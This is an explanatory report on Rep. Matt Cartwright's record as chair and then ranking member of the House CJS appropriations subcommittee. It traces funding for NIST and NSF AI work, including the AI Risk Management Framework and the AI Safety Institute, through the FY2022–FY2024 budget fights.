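# Matt Cartwright and House funding for NIST and AI, 2021 to 2024

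## What power over NIST's budget did Cartwright hold?

Matt Cartwright, a Democrat, represented northeastern Pennsylvania in the US House of Representatives from 2013 until the start of 2025. In 2021 and 2022 he chaired the House appropriations subcommittee for Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies (CJS). After Republicans won the House, he was the subcommittee's ranking member, its senior Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. Each year the subcommittee writes the CJS spending bill, which funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, including its work on the risks of AI.

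Two of NIST's AI efforts took shape while Cartwright held these posts. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance to help organizations that build or use AI systems find, measure and reduce the harm those systems might do. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021, the month Cartwright became chair, and NIST published the first version in January 2023, when he lost the chair. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023 to test advanced AI models, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

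*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), an overview from Congress's nonpartisan research office, explains that a law creating a program provides no money by itself, and that Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. The 2021 law gave NIST a duty, but the appropriators determined how many people NIST could assign to it.

### The chair and his district

Democrats on the full Appropriations Committee elected Cartwright chair of the CJS subcommittee on January 25, 2021, though the wider party still had to formally approve the choice, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *DeLauro Announces Appropriations Committee Roster* (2021). He had been vice chair under José Serrano of New York, who retired. His statement that day, which appears in SpacePolicyOnline's *New House Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Chair Supports Artemis*, focused on getting "our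 fair share of federal investments" for his home area, helping small businesses after the pandemic, and bringing more federal contracts to local companies.

Cartwright represented a swing district. Donald Trump carried the 8th district, around Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, by 4.4 points in 2020, while Cartwright held it by 3.6 that year and by 2.4 in 2022. His office named well-paid local jobs as his "number one priority" on a 2020 web page, *Jobs and the Economy*. His campaign later claimed that he had brought home more federal investment than any other member of Congress from Pennsylvania. A bill that can pay for public safety or economic development in his own towns is obviously useful to a member in that position, while a risk-management guide for AI developers wins him very few votes. This is a reason to expect local projects near the top of his list, though it doesn't settle what he did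 for NIST.

### What NIST competes with

The CJS bill covers an odd mix of agencies. It funds the whole Justice Department, including the FBI and the federal prisons, as well as NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research. It also funds the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, and the Economic Development Administration, which makes grants to struggling local economies. The jurisdiction list in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* also includes bodies concerned with civil rights, legal aid and marine mammals. Cartwright (2022), in *Chairman Cartwright Statement at Fiscal Year 2023 Member Day Hearing*, described his agencies as driving "technological innovation, economic development, scientific research,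 a fair justice system".

NIST is one of the smaller agencies competing for this funding. In fiscal year (FY) 2021, the last budget before Cartwright's first bill, Congress gave NASA $23.3 billion and NIST a little over $1 billion. A 1 percent change in NASA's budget therefore equaled more than a fifth of NIST's.

All of these agencies share one spending ceiling. Congress sets an overall figure for yearly spending, and the full Appropriations Committee divides it among its 12 subcommittees. A CJS chair who wants another $50 million for NIST has to take it from the FBI, a space telescope, or local grants that his own voters can see, or persuade the full committee to raise his ceiling at another subcommittee's expense. Cartwright chaired CJS in 2021 and 2022, but the full committee, chaired by Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, set his ceiling.

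### From request to law

The annual budget process starts with the president's request, which is due on the first Monday in February but sometimes comes late. Agencies follow with detailed justifications. Neither binds Congress. For FY2021, the Trump administration requested a 12 percent increase for NASA. The CJS subcommittee, with Cartwright as vice chair, kept NASA at $22.6 billion in the House bill, and the enacted level of $23.3 billion was about $2 billion under the request. A chair and a ranking member have much the same standing while officials prepare the request. Lynch (2022) points out in *The House Appropriations Process* that either can press an agency or the White House budget office during that time. The president was from Cartwright's party in all four years.

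Hearings come next, and the chair has more control over them than other members do. He calls them, picks the witnesses and presides. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Chairs* describes these powers for the heads of full committees, but subcommittees work under their parent committee's rules, so a subcommittee chair runs a hearing in much the same way. On May 6, 2021, for example, Cartwright opened the hearing at which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended her department's budget request. He put the requested increase at $2.5 billion in *Chairman Cartwright Statement at the Fiscal Year 2022 Budget Request* (Cartwright, 2021).

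A ranking member has rights in hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), every member who wants to may question each witness for five minutes, and a majority of the minority members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. These rights help members get an official's answer on the record, but they do not include control over funding.

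The subcommittee then writes the bill and the committee report, which accompanies the bill and tells agencies in detail how to use the money. Other members can request a funding level or a sentence in either document. From 2021 they could also request project funding, better known as earmarks, for a named recipient such as a town or a college. The subcommittee decides which requests to accept, change or drop.

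Members vote on the chair's draft, usually called the chair's mark. It is less clear how much a ranking member influences that draft. America Labs' *The Appropriations Playbook* (2026) counts both the chairs and the ranking members among the lawmakers who decide what goes into the first version. The House Appropriations Committee's *The Appropriations Committee* uses the vaguer phrase "subcommittee leaders". Both are probably right, since a sensible chair takes requests from the other side to help the bill pass, but the ranking member is still bargaining over a draft that belongs to the chair.

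For AI, the report can matter more than the bill. The bill typically gives an agency a lump sum for each account, and the report divides up the sum and adds instructions. These instructions vary in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2023) explains. "Encourages" and "urges" leave an agency some room, while "directs" and "shall" leave very little. Report language is not law unless the bill's text makes it so, but agencies generally follow it, and appropriators can punish those that don't. In its report on the FY2021 CJS bill, the House committee warned that if agencies ignored its wishes, it might write the details into law and take away their freedom to shift money. So whoever drafts the report can tell NIST to spend a specific amount on AI, or to finish a specific piece of guidance, without changing the statute.

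The subcommittee votes on the draft first, and then the full committee does. Any member can offer amendments to the bill or the report at these sessions, but an amendment needs a majority to pass. When Cartwright was chair, the CJS subcommittee had seven Democrats and four Republicans, not counting the full committee's leaders. When he was ranking member, it had eight Republicans and five Democrats. An amendment to restore money for NIST would have needed Republican votes in 2023 or 2024, and under the ceiling it would normally have needed an offsetting cut elsewhere.

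Members on the losing side can always put their objections in writing. Once the full committee approves a bill, any member may give notice of dissent, and members then have at least two more days to file signed views for printing in the committee report. These minority views don't change the funding amounts, but they are valuable evidence of which cuts the minority chose to object to by name.

The majority still controls the process on the House floor through the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may offer. Each amendment usually gets ten minutes of debate. The two parties split an hour of general debate, and the chair and ranking member of the Appropriations Committee, or people they designate, allocate the time. A ranking member can use the floor debate to make his case to the whole House and to the Senate, which is the audience that matters by this point.

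The minority party in the House has more influence once the House has to agree with the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and neither party had 60 seats in these years, so a final bill needed support from both. Members of the two Appropriations Committees negotiate the text, along with an explanatory statement that settles which of the House and Senate directions stand. For most bills, the main negotiators are the "four corners", the chair and ranking member from each chamber, so Cartwright had a place in these talks in either post. Both he and the Republicans who drafted the House bill knew it was an opening offer. As ranking member he also had strong allies in the talks, since Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House throughout 2023 and 2024.

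A place in the talks does not, however, give a negotiator a veto. In 2025 DeLauro, by then the full committee's ranking member, raised a provision with the other three top appropriators that would have limited the president's ability to cancel funds late in the year. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the stopgap bill did not include it. Her party controlled neither chamber nor the presidency at the time, so her position was much weaker than Cartwright's had been. The explanatory statement is also a joint product that rarely shows who asked for what, so an increase for NIST in a final law is weak evidence that any one negotiator won it.

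Congress often has not passed a final spending law when the fiscal year begins on October 1. Saturno and Lynch count only four fiscal years since FY1977, the last being FY1997, for which it finished all its regular spending bills on time. Until a final law passes, Congress uses a continuing resolution, which holds agencies at or near their previous funding level and usually forbids new programs. An agency that has just taken on a new job, as NIST had with AI, may therefore have to wait for the money to do it. Party leaders and the heads of the Appropriations Committees write these resolutions, generally without a committee vote or report, so a subcommittee chair loses most of his special powers.

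### Three accounts and a misleading total

NIST's regular funding comes through three accounts, which the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022) describes. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and AI work. Industrial Technology Services pays for programs that help manufacturers, chiefly the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose centers advise smaller firms in all 50 states and Puerto Rico. Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs at NIST's campuses in Maryland and Colorado, as well as many buildings unrelated to NIST.

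That last item comes from earmarks. Members of Congress have used NIST's construction account to fund projects in their states, and these sums can exceed the money for the agency's own construction. In its FY2025 request, NIST (2024) removed $332.3 million of one-time local projects from the account and requested $311.5 million for the whole account, including a major renovation.

NIST's total budget can rise or fall sharply while its research funding barely changes. *Final FY19 Appropriations* (Schwarber, 2019) reported an 18 percent cut in the agency's enacted total for FY2019. The entire cut came from construction, because Congress had funded extra building work the year before, and the research budget stayed flat. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that the enacted total for FY2026 rose by $690.2 million over the previous year, while money for NIST's own research fell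 by $13.3 million. Local projects account for $663 million of the increase.

Looking only at STRS does not fully solve the problem, because Congress has begun to put earmarks there as well. In FY2026, the same law that cut the laboratories increased the STRS account by $392 million, or about 46 percent. The STRS total is therefore a misleading measure of support for AI research, which fell that year.

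The authorized levels are also a poor guide to what NIST actually received. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed NIST to keep supporting AI and authorized $979.1 million for STRS in FY2023, rising to $1.28 billion in FY2027. Such authorizations permit funding but don't provide it. Laws from 2007 and 2010 were meant to double the budgets of NIST's laboratories and construction, along with those of two other science agencies, but the NIST accounts grew by only 42.3 percent in the ten years to FY2016.

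Even an accurate figure for laboratory research does not show how much goes to AI. The same account pays for cybersecurity, communications, and the physical measurements NIST has made since 1901, and the agency has a good deal of discretion over how to divide the money. When it faced the FY2026 cut, NIST chose to protect its work on emerging technologies, cybersecurity, communications networks and measurement services, and to spread the cut over everything else. Appropriators who want a particular amount to go to AI have to specify it, usually in the committee report.

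## What did Cartwright's two bills as chair do for NIST and AI?

While Cartwright was chair, his subcommittee produced two CJS bills, H.R. 4505 for FY2022 and H.R. 8256 for FY2023. Both proposed large increases for NIST's laboratories and reserved a small part of the money for AI. In FY2022, Congress gave the laboratories far less than the House committee had proposed, and most of the growth it approved went to buildings and equipment at universities.

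The House Appropriations Committee issued a report on each bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2022* (2021) and *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2023* (2022). The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude emergency money, which for FY2022 was $22 million for STRS and $25 million for NSF (House Appropriations Committee, 2022).

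| | FY2021 enacted | FY2022 request | FY2022 House bill | FY2022 enacted | FY2023 request | FY2023 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,034.5 | 1,497.2 | 1,369.1 | 1,230.1 | 1,467.5 | 1,474.2 |
| STRS | 788.0 | 915.6 | 937.6 | 850.0 | 974.9 | 953.0 |
| NSF | 8,486.8 | 10,169.3 | 9,634.0 | 8,838.0 | 10,492.1 | 9,631.2 |

For FY2022, the committee proposed raising STRS funding 19 percent above the enacted FY2021 level, to $22 million more than President Biden had requested. Its total for NIST was still $128 million below his request, because it proposed less than he wanted for manufacturing institutes and construction. The FY2023 bill would have given STRS $22 million less than the request, but extra construction money, most of it for local projects, pushed the NIST total slightly above the request. Both bills would have increased NSF's funding, but by much less than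 Biden wanted.

### AI in the FY2022 House report

The committee reserved at least $12.5 million more for AI at NIST than the agency had in FY2021. Quantum research got the same increase, cybersecurity got $15 million, and climate and energy measurement got $20 million. AI made up about 8 percent of the proposed growth in STRS.

NIST also received two AI assignments. It had 270 days after the bill became law to review the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had created to study AI and national defense, and explain how it would respond to the recommendations. The committee also reminded NIST of the previous year's instructions on the AI Risk Management Framework and asked for an update "as soon as is practicable", but set no deadline and specified no funding for that work.

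NSF's AI budget was far larger. The committee proposed up to $724 million for AI grants and research, which matched the request and was $112 million above FY2021. At least $50 million of the increase was for training workers in AI and other new technologies, with particular attention to community colleges and minority-serving institutions. The committee also urged NSF to invest in high-performance computing, including for AI, and to give scientists wider access to it.

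In its FY2022 report, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it "continues to urge NSF to invest in the ethical and safe development of AI". This is the closest the report comes to funding AI safety research, but the passage includes no dollar amount. The report was the first of Cartwright's chairmanship, so "continues" indicates that the committee held this position before he became chair. The committee was also still waiting for a study of AI and bias that it had ordered from NSF the year before.

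The $12.5 million is a minimum ("no less than"), but the $724 million is a maximum ("up to"), so NSF could spend much less on AI and still comply. A year later the committee described $686 million as $50 million above the FY2022 level, so NSF apparently spent only $636 million on AI in FY2022. That is an increase of about $24 million, instead of the $112 million in the House bill.

### What survived in the final law

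Congress passed the FY2022 law in March 2022, more than five months into the fiscal year. In the explanatory statement for the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022*, the negotiators named a House report for that year but no Senate report. They gave the House report's language "the same weight" as their own and told agencies to comply with it unless it conflicted with the final text.

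This made the House report unusually powerful, because a sentence from Cartwright's subcommittee could bind NIST even if the final deal didn't repeat it. For example, the final text on NIST didn't mention the review of the national security commission's work, so the 270-day deadline stood. In June 2022 the committee wrote that it was looking forward to receiving the review.

Negotiators explicitly declined to adopt the House amounts for programs within STRS. Instead of the House's $12.5 million increase for AI, they set a floor of $31 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is an increase and the second is a total. The $31 million was 3.6 percent of STRS funding. Negotiators also set a floor of $49 million for quantum research.

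The final text went further than the House report on the AI work itself, however. Congress ordered NIST to keep developing the risk framework with outside groups, covering the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems. The House had made only a vague request for an update, but the final text gave NIST 180 days, until September 2022, to report on its progress and say when it would finish the first version.

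Congress also directed NIST to develop resources that governments, companies and universities could use to train and test AI systems, model their behavior and compare them. It encouraged the agency to improve its test of facial recognition software as an earlier Senate report had outlined. None of this testing language appears in the House report's instructions to NIST, so it is poor evidence of what Cartwright's subcommittee asked for.

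### Where the FY2022 increase went

NIST's enacted total rose by $195.6 million, or 19 percent, in FY2022. The breakdown by account below shows how much of this increase could have gone to AI.

Construction funding rose from $80 million to $205.6 million. The entire increase went to seven outside building projects listed by Congress, leaving NIST's own campuses with the same $80 million as before. Manufacturing programs gained $8 million, all of it for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. STRS gained $62 million, but $37.6 million of that went to 20 outside projects, mostly at universities.

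| Part of the FY2022 increase | Millions of dollars | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|
| Outside construction projects | 125.6 | 64.2% |
| Outside projects within STRS | 37.6 | 19.2% |
| NIST's own laboratory programs | 24.4 | 12.5% |
| Manufacturing programs | 8.0 | 4.1% |

NIST received $24.4 million in new laboratory funding, one-eighth of the headline increase, and much less than that was available for AI. The same money had to cover increases for climate measurement and cybersecurity, and Congress expected NIST to pay for cleaning up and restarting its research reactor from its existing accounts.

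The House bill, H.R. 4505, would have raised STRS by $149.6 million, and the committee listed no local projects in its plans for NIST. The laboratories ended up with about a sixth of that increase for their own programs.

NIST's growth went to local projects that entered its budget in the final agreement, so Cartwright's bill was not to blame for that shift. The largest was $60 million for research facilities at the University of South Alabama's medical school, almost twice the minimum for all of NIST's AI work. None of the 27 projects was in Pennsylvania, and none had AI in its title.

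### The FY2023 bill

As a proposal, Cartwright's second bill was better for NIST's laboratories than the FY2022 law had been. Without local projects in either year, NIST's own STRS money would have grown by $122.5 million, or 15 percent. The overall STRS increase was $103 million, smaller than the one in his first bill, but it was measured from an FY2022 base that included $37.6 million for local projects outside NIST. The $122.5 million was half of the proposed growth in NIST's total funding. The rest was for manufacturing programs and NIST's own buildings, while spending on local projects would have fallen slightly.

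AI was to receive at least $9 million more than in FY2022. Added to the FY2022 minimum, this implies a total of at least $40 million. AI was again one of several priorities, behind climate measurement, cybersecurity and quantum research.

This time the House bill included local projects in NIST's accounts, worth $18.1 million in STRS and $141.2 million in construction. Only one had AI in its title, a $2 million Center for Equitable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Morgan State University in Maryland. The third-largest of the 18 construction projects was in Cartwright's district, where the University of Scranton was to get $16.6 million for a center for workforce development and applied research in health, science and cybersecurity.

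The committee's list of NIST projects doesn't name their sponsors, though members usually request projects for their own districts. The Scranton project was also a one-time building grant, while NIST's AI research is a yearly program. Still, the project was worth nearly twice the minimum increase for AI at NIST, which fits the incentives of a member in a close district.

In its AI instructions, the House Appropriations Committee repeated the previous year's request about the risk framework word for word, even though Congress had since set a firmer deadline. This suggests that staff carried the passage forward without much thought, which is a reason not to treat it as evidence of Cartwright's personal commitment.

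The committee added language encouraging NIST to find ways to measure and manage bias in AI systems, and to give organizations technical guidance on testing algorithms for bias before adopting them. It also proposed at least $9.5 million for NIST's part in setting standards for critical and emerging technologies, $6.5 million more than in FY2022, citing China's growing role in international standards bodies. That money was not specifically for AI.

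The committee proposed up to $686 million for AI at NSF, matching the request, and backed expanding the National AI Research Institutes. It repeated its call for ethical and safe development and encouraged research on how biased algorithms affect decisions about jobs, housing and credit. It suggested partner agencies, including NIST.

The most specific safety passage concerned the algorithms that recommend and moderate online content. The committee urged NSF to support more research into their safety and ethical effects, including technical methods to make unexpected harm less likely. It gave the agency 180 days to report on its efforts but again did not specify an amount of funding. In the FY2023 report, the committee treated AI safety mainly as a matter of discrimination and the effects of online platforms. It did not ask NIST to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, a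 task that later became the job of the AI Safety Institute.

### Cartwright's own part

Cartwright submitted both reports to the House, but that was a formal duty of the bill's manager. The reports attribute their views to "the Committee" and don't identify who drafted the AI passages. Members, staff or agencies could have supplied them.

The evidence of his influence on the bill as a whole is better. In their minority views from July 2021, two senior Republicans thanked Cartwright and his staff for including many of their members' changes in his manager's amendment, a package of revisions the chair offers in committee. They didn't say whether any of these changes concerned NIST or AI.

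A chair has more discretion over hearings, but AI was not prominent in them. The subcommittee held nine hearings for the FY2022 bill. Five were oversight hearings, on federal prisons, management of the Justice Department, climate services, the Economic Development Administration and violent extremism. The other four covered the budget requests of NSF, NASA and the Justice and Commerce departments. For FY2023 it held budget hearings with the same four agencies and one hearing for other members of Congress. None of the 14 hearings was specifically about NIST or AI, and no NIST official was listed as a witness.

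The commerce secretary testified in both years, so members could still ask about NIST. But Cartwright's remarks about science at these hearings were general. In 2022, for example, he described the agencies his subcommittee funded as drivers of innovation and research. Such remarks are evidence that he supported science, but only weak evidence that he was particularly interested in AI.

Both committee reports list NIST's AI research, along with quantum science, among investments in jobs and economic growth. The House Appropriations Committee justified its first AI increase by saying the technology could lead to breakthroughs that would improve Americans' lives. It discussed the risk framework in a separate paragraph and gave it no funding of its own.

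### Republican objections

The full committee approved the FY2022 bill on July 15, 2021, by 33 votes to 26, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. It had first rejected six Republican amendments, none of which mentioned NIST or AI. Five dealt with abortion, patents on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, conditions on police grants, gun buybacks and private prisons. The sixth, which would have moved $8.6 million from NSF's research account to its inspector general, failed by 25 votes to 33.

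Kay Granger of Texas and Robert Aderholt of Alabama, the ranking members of the full committee and the CJS subcommittee, signed the minority views in both years. In 2021 they welcomed the money for NASA and for enforcing trade laws. They complained mainly that new conditions on police grants would tie up more than $1.1 billion. They also objected to the loss of longstanding provisions on guns and abortion.

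Their fiscal objection was that the bill "simply spends too much". It raised total CJS spending by more than $10 billion, with double-digit percentage increases at many agencies. They didn't name NIST, but the bill proposed a 32 percent increase for it.

The Democratic majority had argued earlier in the same report that investments in science, manufacturing and local economies were especially important while the country was still dealing with the pandemic's economic damage. It justified the police conditions by saying that longstanding mistreatment of African Americans and other minorities demanded immediate reform.

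By 2022 the minority views no longer included the complaint about police grants. Granger and Aderholt again wrote that the bill spent too much, and this time they tied federal spending to record inflation. Democrats again called the spending on science and jobs "responsible investments".

The two sides were close on AI. Granger and Aderholt praised the FY2023 bill's investments in AI, quantum computing, 5G research and advanced manufacturing as good for American innovation, competitiveness and security. They objected to the bill's total spending. A lower total could still leave less money for NIST's AI work, even if neither party meant to cut it.

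## How did Cartwright answer the cuts for 2024?

Cartwright opposed the Republican CJS bill for FY2024, then voted for the bipartisan law that replaced it. That law gave NSF $570 million less than the Republicans proposed and cut NIST's total by about 10 percent. In his floor speech, he defended the law mainly for the funding it kept for law enforcement, climate research and legal aid, and for the policy conditions that negotiators removed. He did not name NIST, NSF or AI in the speech.

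The figures below are in millions of dollars. NSF's FY2023 figure includes some supplemental money, which makes a large difference to the comparison.

| | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 request | FY2024 House bill | FY2024 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,632.0 | 1,476.9 | 1,460.0 |
| STRS | 953.0 | 994.9 | 1,019.9 | 1,080.0 |
| NSF | 9,539.0 | 11,354.7 | 9,630.1 | 9,060.0 |

### The Republican bill

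Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chaired the CJS subcommittee in 2023. He opened its drafting session on July 14 by saying the country's finances required "very significant and difficult spending reductions". In the House Appropriations Committee's *Remarks* (2023), he attributed the cuts to the House budget resolution and to the spending ceiling the full committee had given him.

That ceiling was lower than the budget agreement between Congress and the White House required. Earlier in the summer, they had agreed to cap total discretionary spending for FY2024 at $1.59 trillion, about 9 percent below FY2023. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science funding, reported in its *Analysis of the Senate FY 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies* that the Senate committee wrote a $71.7 billion CJS bill to fit the cap. The House bill came to $58.7 billion, $13 billion less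 than the Senate's and 29 percent below the FY2023 level.

House Republicans set out their case in *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, issued in the fall. They wanted to return most agencies to FY2022 levels or lower, close more than 70 programs and offices, and freeze or cut more than 40 accounts. They argued that federal spending had grown out of control and that some programs had become "agency slush funds and social justice initiatives".

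Republicans partly exempted research from the cuts, proposing more money for NSF and NASA, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. At NSF, they backed the new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which helps turn research into products, and wanted to spread research money across more states. They also wanted to stop NSF from spending its education money on what they called the administration's "activist equity initiatives".

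Republicans proposed cutting NIST's total by $150.3 million, all of it from construction, which would have fallen by $242.3 million. They proposed $66.9 million more for STRS, the account that funds laboratory research, bringing it to $25 million above President Biden's request. They also proposed $25 million more for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

Anyone who cared only about the size of NIST's research account would have had little reason to oppose this bill. But it doesn't amount to a Republican plan for AI safety. The summary of highlights in the explanatory materials covers NIST's manufacturing programs at some length and doesn't mention AI.

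The cuts fell hardest on parts of the CJS bill other than NIST, so Cartwright had much else to object to. Republicans proposed to halve the Economic Development Administration's budget, cut the FBI's by 9 percent, and reduce NOAA's main operating account to below its FY2022 level. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2023), from the climate politics site Hill Heat, put the cut to the National Weather Service's operating budget at 15 percent.

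### Cartwright's case against it

Cartwright spoke at the subcommittee's July 14 markup and again before the Rules Committee. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Statement* lists both sets of remarks but describes only the second as "in opposition" to the bill. Neither one-line entry mentions NIST, NSF or AI, but the entries are too short to show whether he raised them.

His party's message is clearer. House Appropriations Committee Democrats said that the bill "defunds law enforcement, makes us less safe, and hurts our economy", both on the day Republicans released their draft and when the subcommittee approved it, according to their *Press Release*. This is a shrewd line against Republicans who were cutting the FBI, but it is the party's rather than Cartwright's own, and it doesn't mention research.

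Minority views would normally help show how Cartwright responded, but Democrats had no opportunity to file any for FY2024 because Republicans never took the bill through the full committee. On August 1, 2023, APLU (2023), an association of public universities, noted that the full committee had not yet considered the bill. Republicans introduced it directly in the House as H.R. 5893 on October 6 (Bill Sponsor, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*, 2023).

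The full House committee did not vote on the bill, so there was no committee report in which members could print a dissent. Cartwright's speeches are therefore the record of his dissent for this year. In place of a report, the majority produced explanatory materials, which describe what "the Committee" wants much as a report would. The Senate committee published an ordinary report on its own bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), on July 13.

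Because the bill skipped the full committee, Democrats also lost a chance to offer amendments. They would probably have lost the votes, but an amendment to add money for NIST or AI testing would have shown which members wanted the money and what they would cut to pay for it.

### The November failure

The Rules Committee met on H.R. 5893, the CJS bill, on November 14, 2023, presumably the meeting where Cartwright spoke against it. The committee produced a rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate, covering both the CJS bill and an unrelated bill on Iran. The rule provided for the usual hour of general debate, and Cartwright was the obvious person to lead for the Democrats.

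That debate never took place because the House voted down the rule on November 15. *House Republicans Fail to Pass Rule for Spending Bill* (Goddard, 2023) reported the count that day as 198 to 223. The House did not vote on the bill itself. The majority party normally passes its own rules without the other party's votes, so Republican defections or absences must have caused the defeat. Goddard quoted the congressional reporter Jake Sherman, who concluded that House Republicans could not pass party-line rules for their own spending bills.

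This mattered more to the final outcome than any speech against the bill. If Republicans could not get their version to the floor, they would need Democratic votes for whatever replaced it, and Democratic negotiators could demand concessions in return.

### Why he backed the March law

The two parties reached a deal five months into the fiscal year, after Congress had passed three stopgap laws. On March 6, 2024, the House took up a package of six spending bills, including CJS, under a procedure that needs no rule but requires a two-thirds majority, so it could not pass with Republican votes alone. The package passed 339 to 85, and Cartwright voted yes, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2024). All but two of the votes against it came from Republicans. The Senate approved it 75 to 22 on March 8, and President Biden signed it the next day.

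Cartwright said on the floor that the bill "preserves solid funding for an array of important public investments". His first example was the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, at $175 million, followed by level funding for NOAA's climate research and NASA's earth science. He had three minutes to speak and spent part of them thanking staff and colleagues. His full speech is in the Congressional Record.

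Most of the rest of the speech was about law and justice. Cartwright credited Democratic leaders and his subcommittee colleagues with forcing out nearly 70 policy riders (conditions attached to spending) on subjects such as the environment, immigration, women's health and guns. He welcomed the rejection of a $400 million cut to the FBI. He also listed increases of $13 million for programs on violence against women and $8 million for antitrust enforcement, along with unchanged funding for legal aid and prison officers.

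He did not name NIST, NSF or AI. The only part of NIST's budget he mentioned was the manufacturing partnership, which helps small factories. A three-minute speech on a bill covering dozens of agencies has to leave out a great deal, and a supporter has little reason to draw attention to the cuts, but Cartwright did choose his examples and did not include AI safety.

His first example was also odd, because the Republican bill he had opposed would have given the manufacturing partnership $200 million, $25 million more than the law he was praising. That bill would, however, have restored a requirement for the centers to cover part of their costs from other sources. Republicans had also proposed more money for NSF than the final law provided.

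Cartwright's votes make more sense if he was judging the whole bill. The law's discretionary allocation, the measure Republicans used, was $66.5 billion, $7.9 billion more than the House bill's. The actual difference was larger because the negotiators found money that did not count against the allocation. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024* lists $75.4 billion in non-defense resources, although the non-defense part of the allocation was only $60.2 billion. Adding $6.4 billion for defense gives the $81.8 billion total that House Appropriations Committee Democrats advertised.

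Rogers and Cartwright could therefore both claim success. In *Rogers Remarks During Floor Consideration of H.R. 4366* (2024), Rogers said that many agencies with important missions faced reductions, and he stressed that the law held most agencies to FY2023 levels or lower. He also called Cartwright "a valued partner and colleague in this effort", which is some evidence that Cartwright took a real part in the negotiations. Rogers praised the law's support for scientific research as a way to counter China, but he didn't name NIST, NSF or AI either.

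Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the deal "a shell game" and complained that Congress had promised to cap spending at $1.59 trillion and was now going to spend $1.66 trillion. He also dismissed the FBI cut, saying that 95 percent of it came from ending a building project in Alabama that a retired senator had championed. If Roy was right, Cartwright's claim to have protected the FBI's regular work holds up well, even though the bureau received less than the year before.

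Roy also said that a stopgap for the rest of the year would have triggered a lower cap of $1.56 trillion. For Cartwright, then, the likely result if the bill failed was a shutdown or a lower cap, not a better deal for science. Republicans would also have been free to reopen the rider fights that Democrats had just won.

No public document describes Democrats giving up NSF funding in exchange for money for the FBI and legal aid. The totals are consistent with such a trade, since the CJS bill grew during the negotiations while NSF's share of it shrank, but agencies that share a spending ceiling can also lose money without anyone singling them out.

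### Did NSF's budget go up or down?

The size of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) cut for FY2024 depends on which FY2023 figure one starts from, because Congress funded NSF in FY2023 partly through the regular CJS bill and partly through a supplemental appropriation. NSF's *Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriations* describes the $9.06 billion the agency received for FY2024 as $479 million below its FY2023 "base", which implies a base of $9.539 billion.

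House Republicans defined "base" differently from NSF. They described their bill as $791.2 million above the FY2023 base and $1,724.6 million below the request. Since the request was $11,354.7 million, their bill provided about $9,630.1 million and their base was about $8,838.8 million, which counts only the regular CJS bill. NSF's base was $700 million higher because NSF counted supplemental money as part of its continuing budget.

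NSF also received supplemental money beyond that, which brought its full FY2023 total to about $9.9 billion by APLU's account. The same two FY2024 figures therefore look quite different against each starting point (in millions of dollars):

| FY2023 starting point | Level | Change in House bill | Change in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular CJS bill only | 8,838.8 | +791.2 (+9%) | +221.2 (+2.5%) |
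| NSF's base | 9,539.0 | +91.0 (+1%) | −479.0 (−5%) |
| All FY2023 money | about 9,900 | about −270 (−3%) | about −840 (−8%) |

The law cut the amount of work NSF could support, although it gave the agency $221 million more than the previous regular bill. NSF had also spent the supplemental money on research, so universities would find less grant money available than in FY2023.

The parts of NSF closest to AI also received less than the agency had requested. NSF planned to spend $989 million on computer and information science, $183 million less than it had asked for. The new technology directorate, which Republicans had singled out for support, received $618 million, just over half of its request.

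### The AI Safety Institute and the effects on NIST

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in early November 2023, after House Republicans had written their bill. The institute spent its first four months under stopgap funding. In the explanatory statement for the March law, negotiators gave the institute its first appropriation by allowing NIST to spend up to $10 million on it.

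The $10 million was a maximum, and it came out of STRS, making up less than 1 percent of that account. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, it would pay for 40 people for one year and leave nothing for computing. As one of the four main negotiators on the CJS bill, Cartwright was in a position to support or resist the provision, but he did not claim credit for it on the floor.

The institute had joined STRS, an account that grew by $127 million, or 13 percent, to $1.08 billion. But about $223 million of the total was for local projects, far more than in FY2023. That left NIST about $857 million for its own programs, so the laboratories had less to spend than the year before.

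In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, reported that after the cuts the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaled back programs. The law that made the cuts left NIST unable to fill many of its existing jobs, though it also allowed the agency to build a team to test advanced AI.

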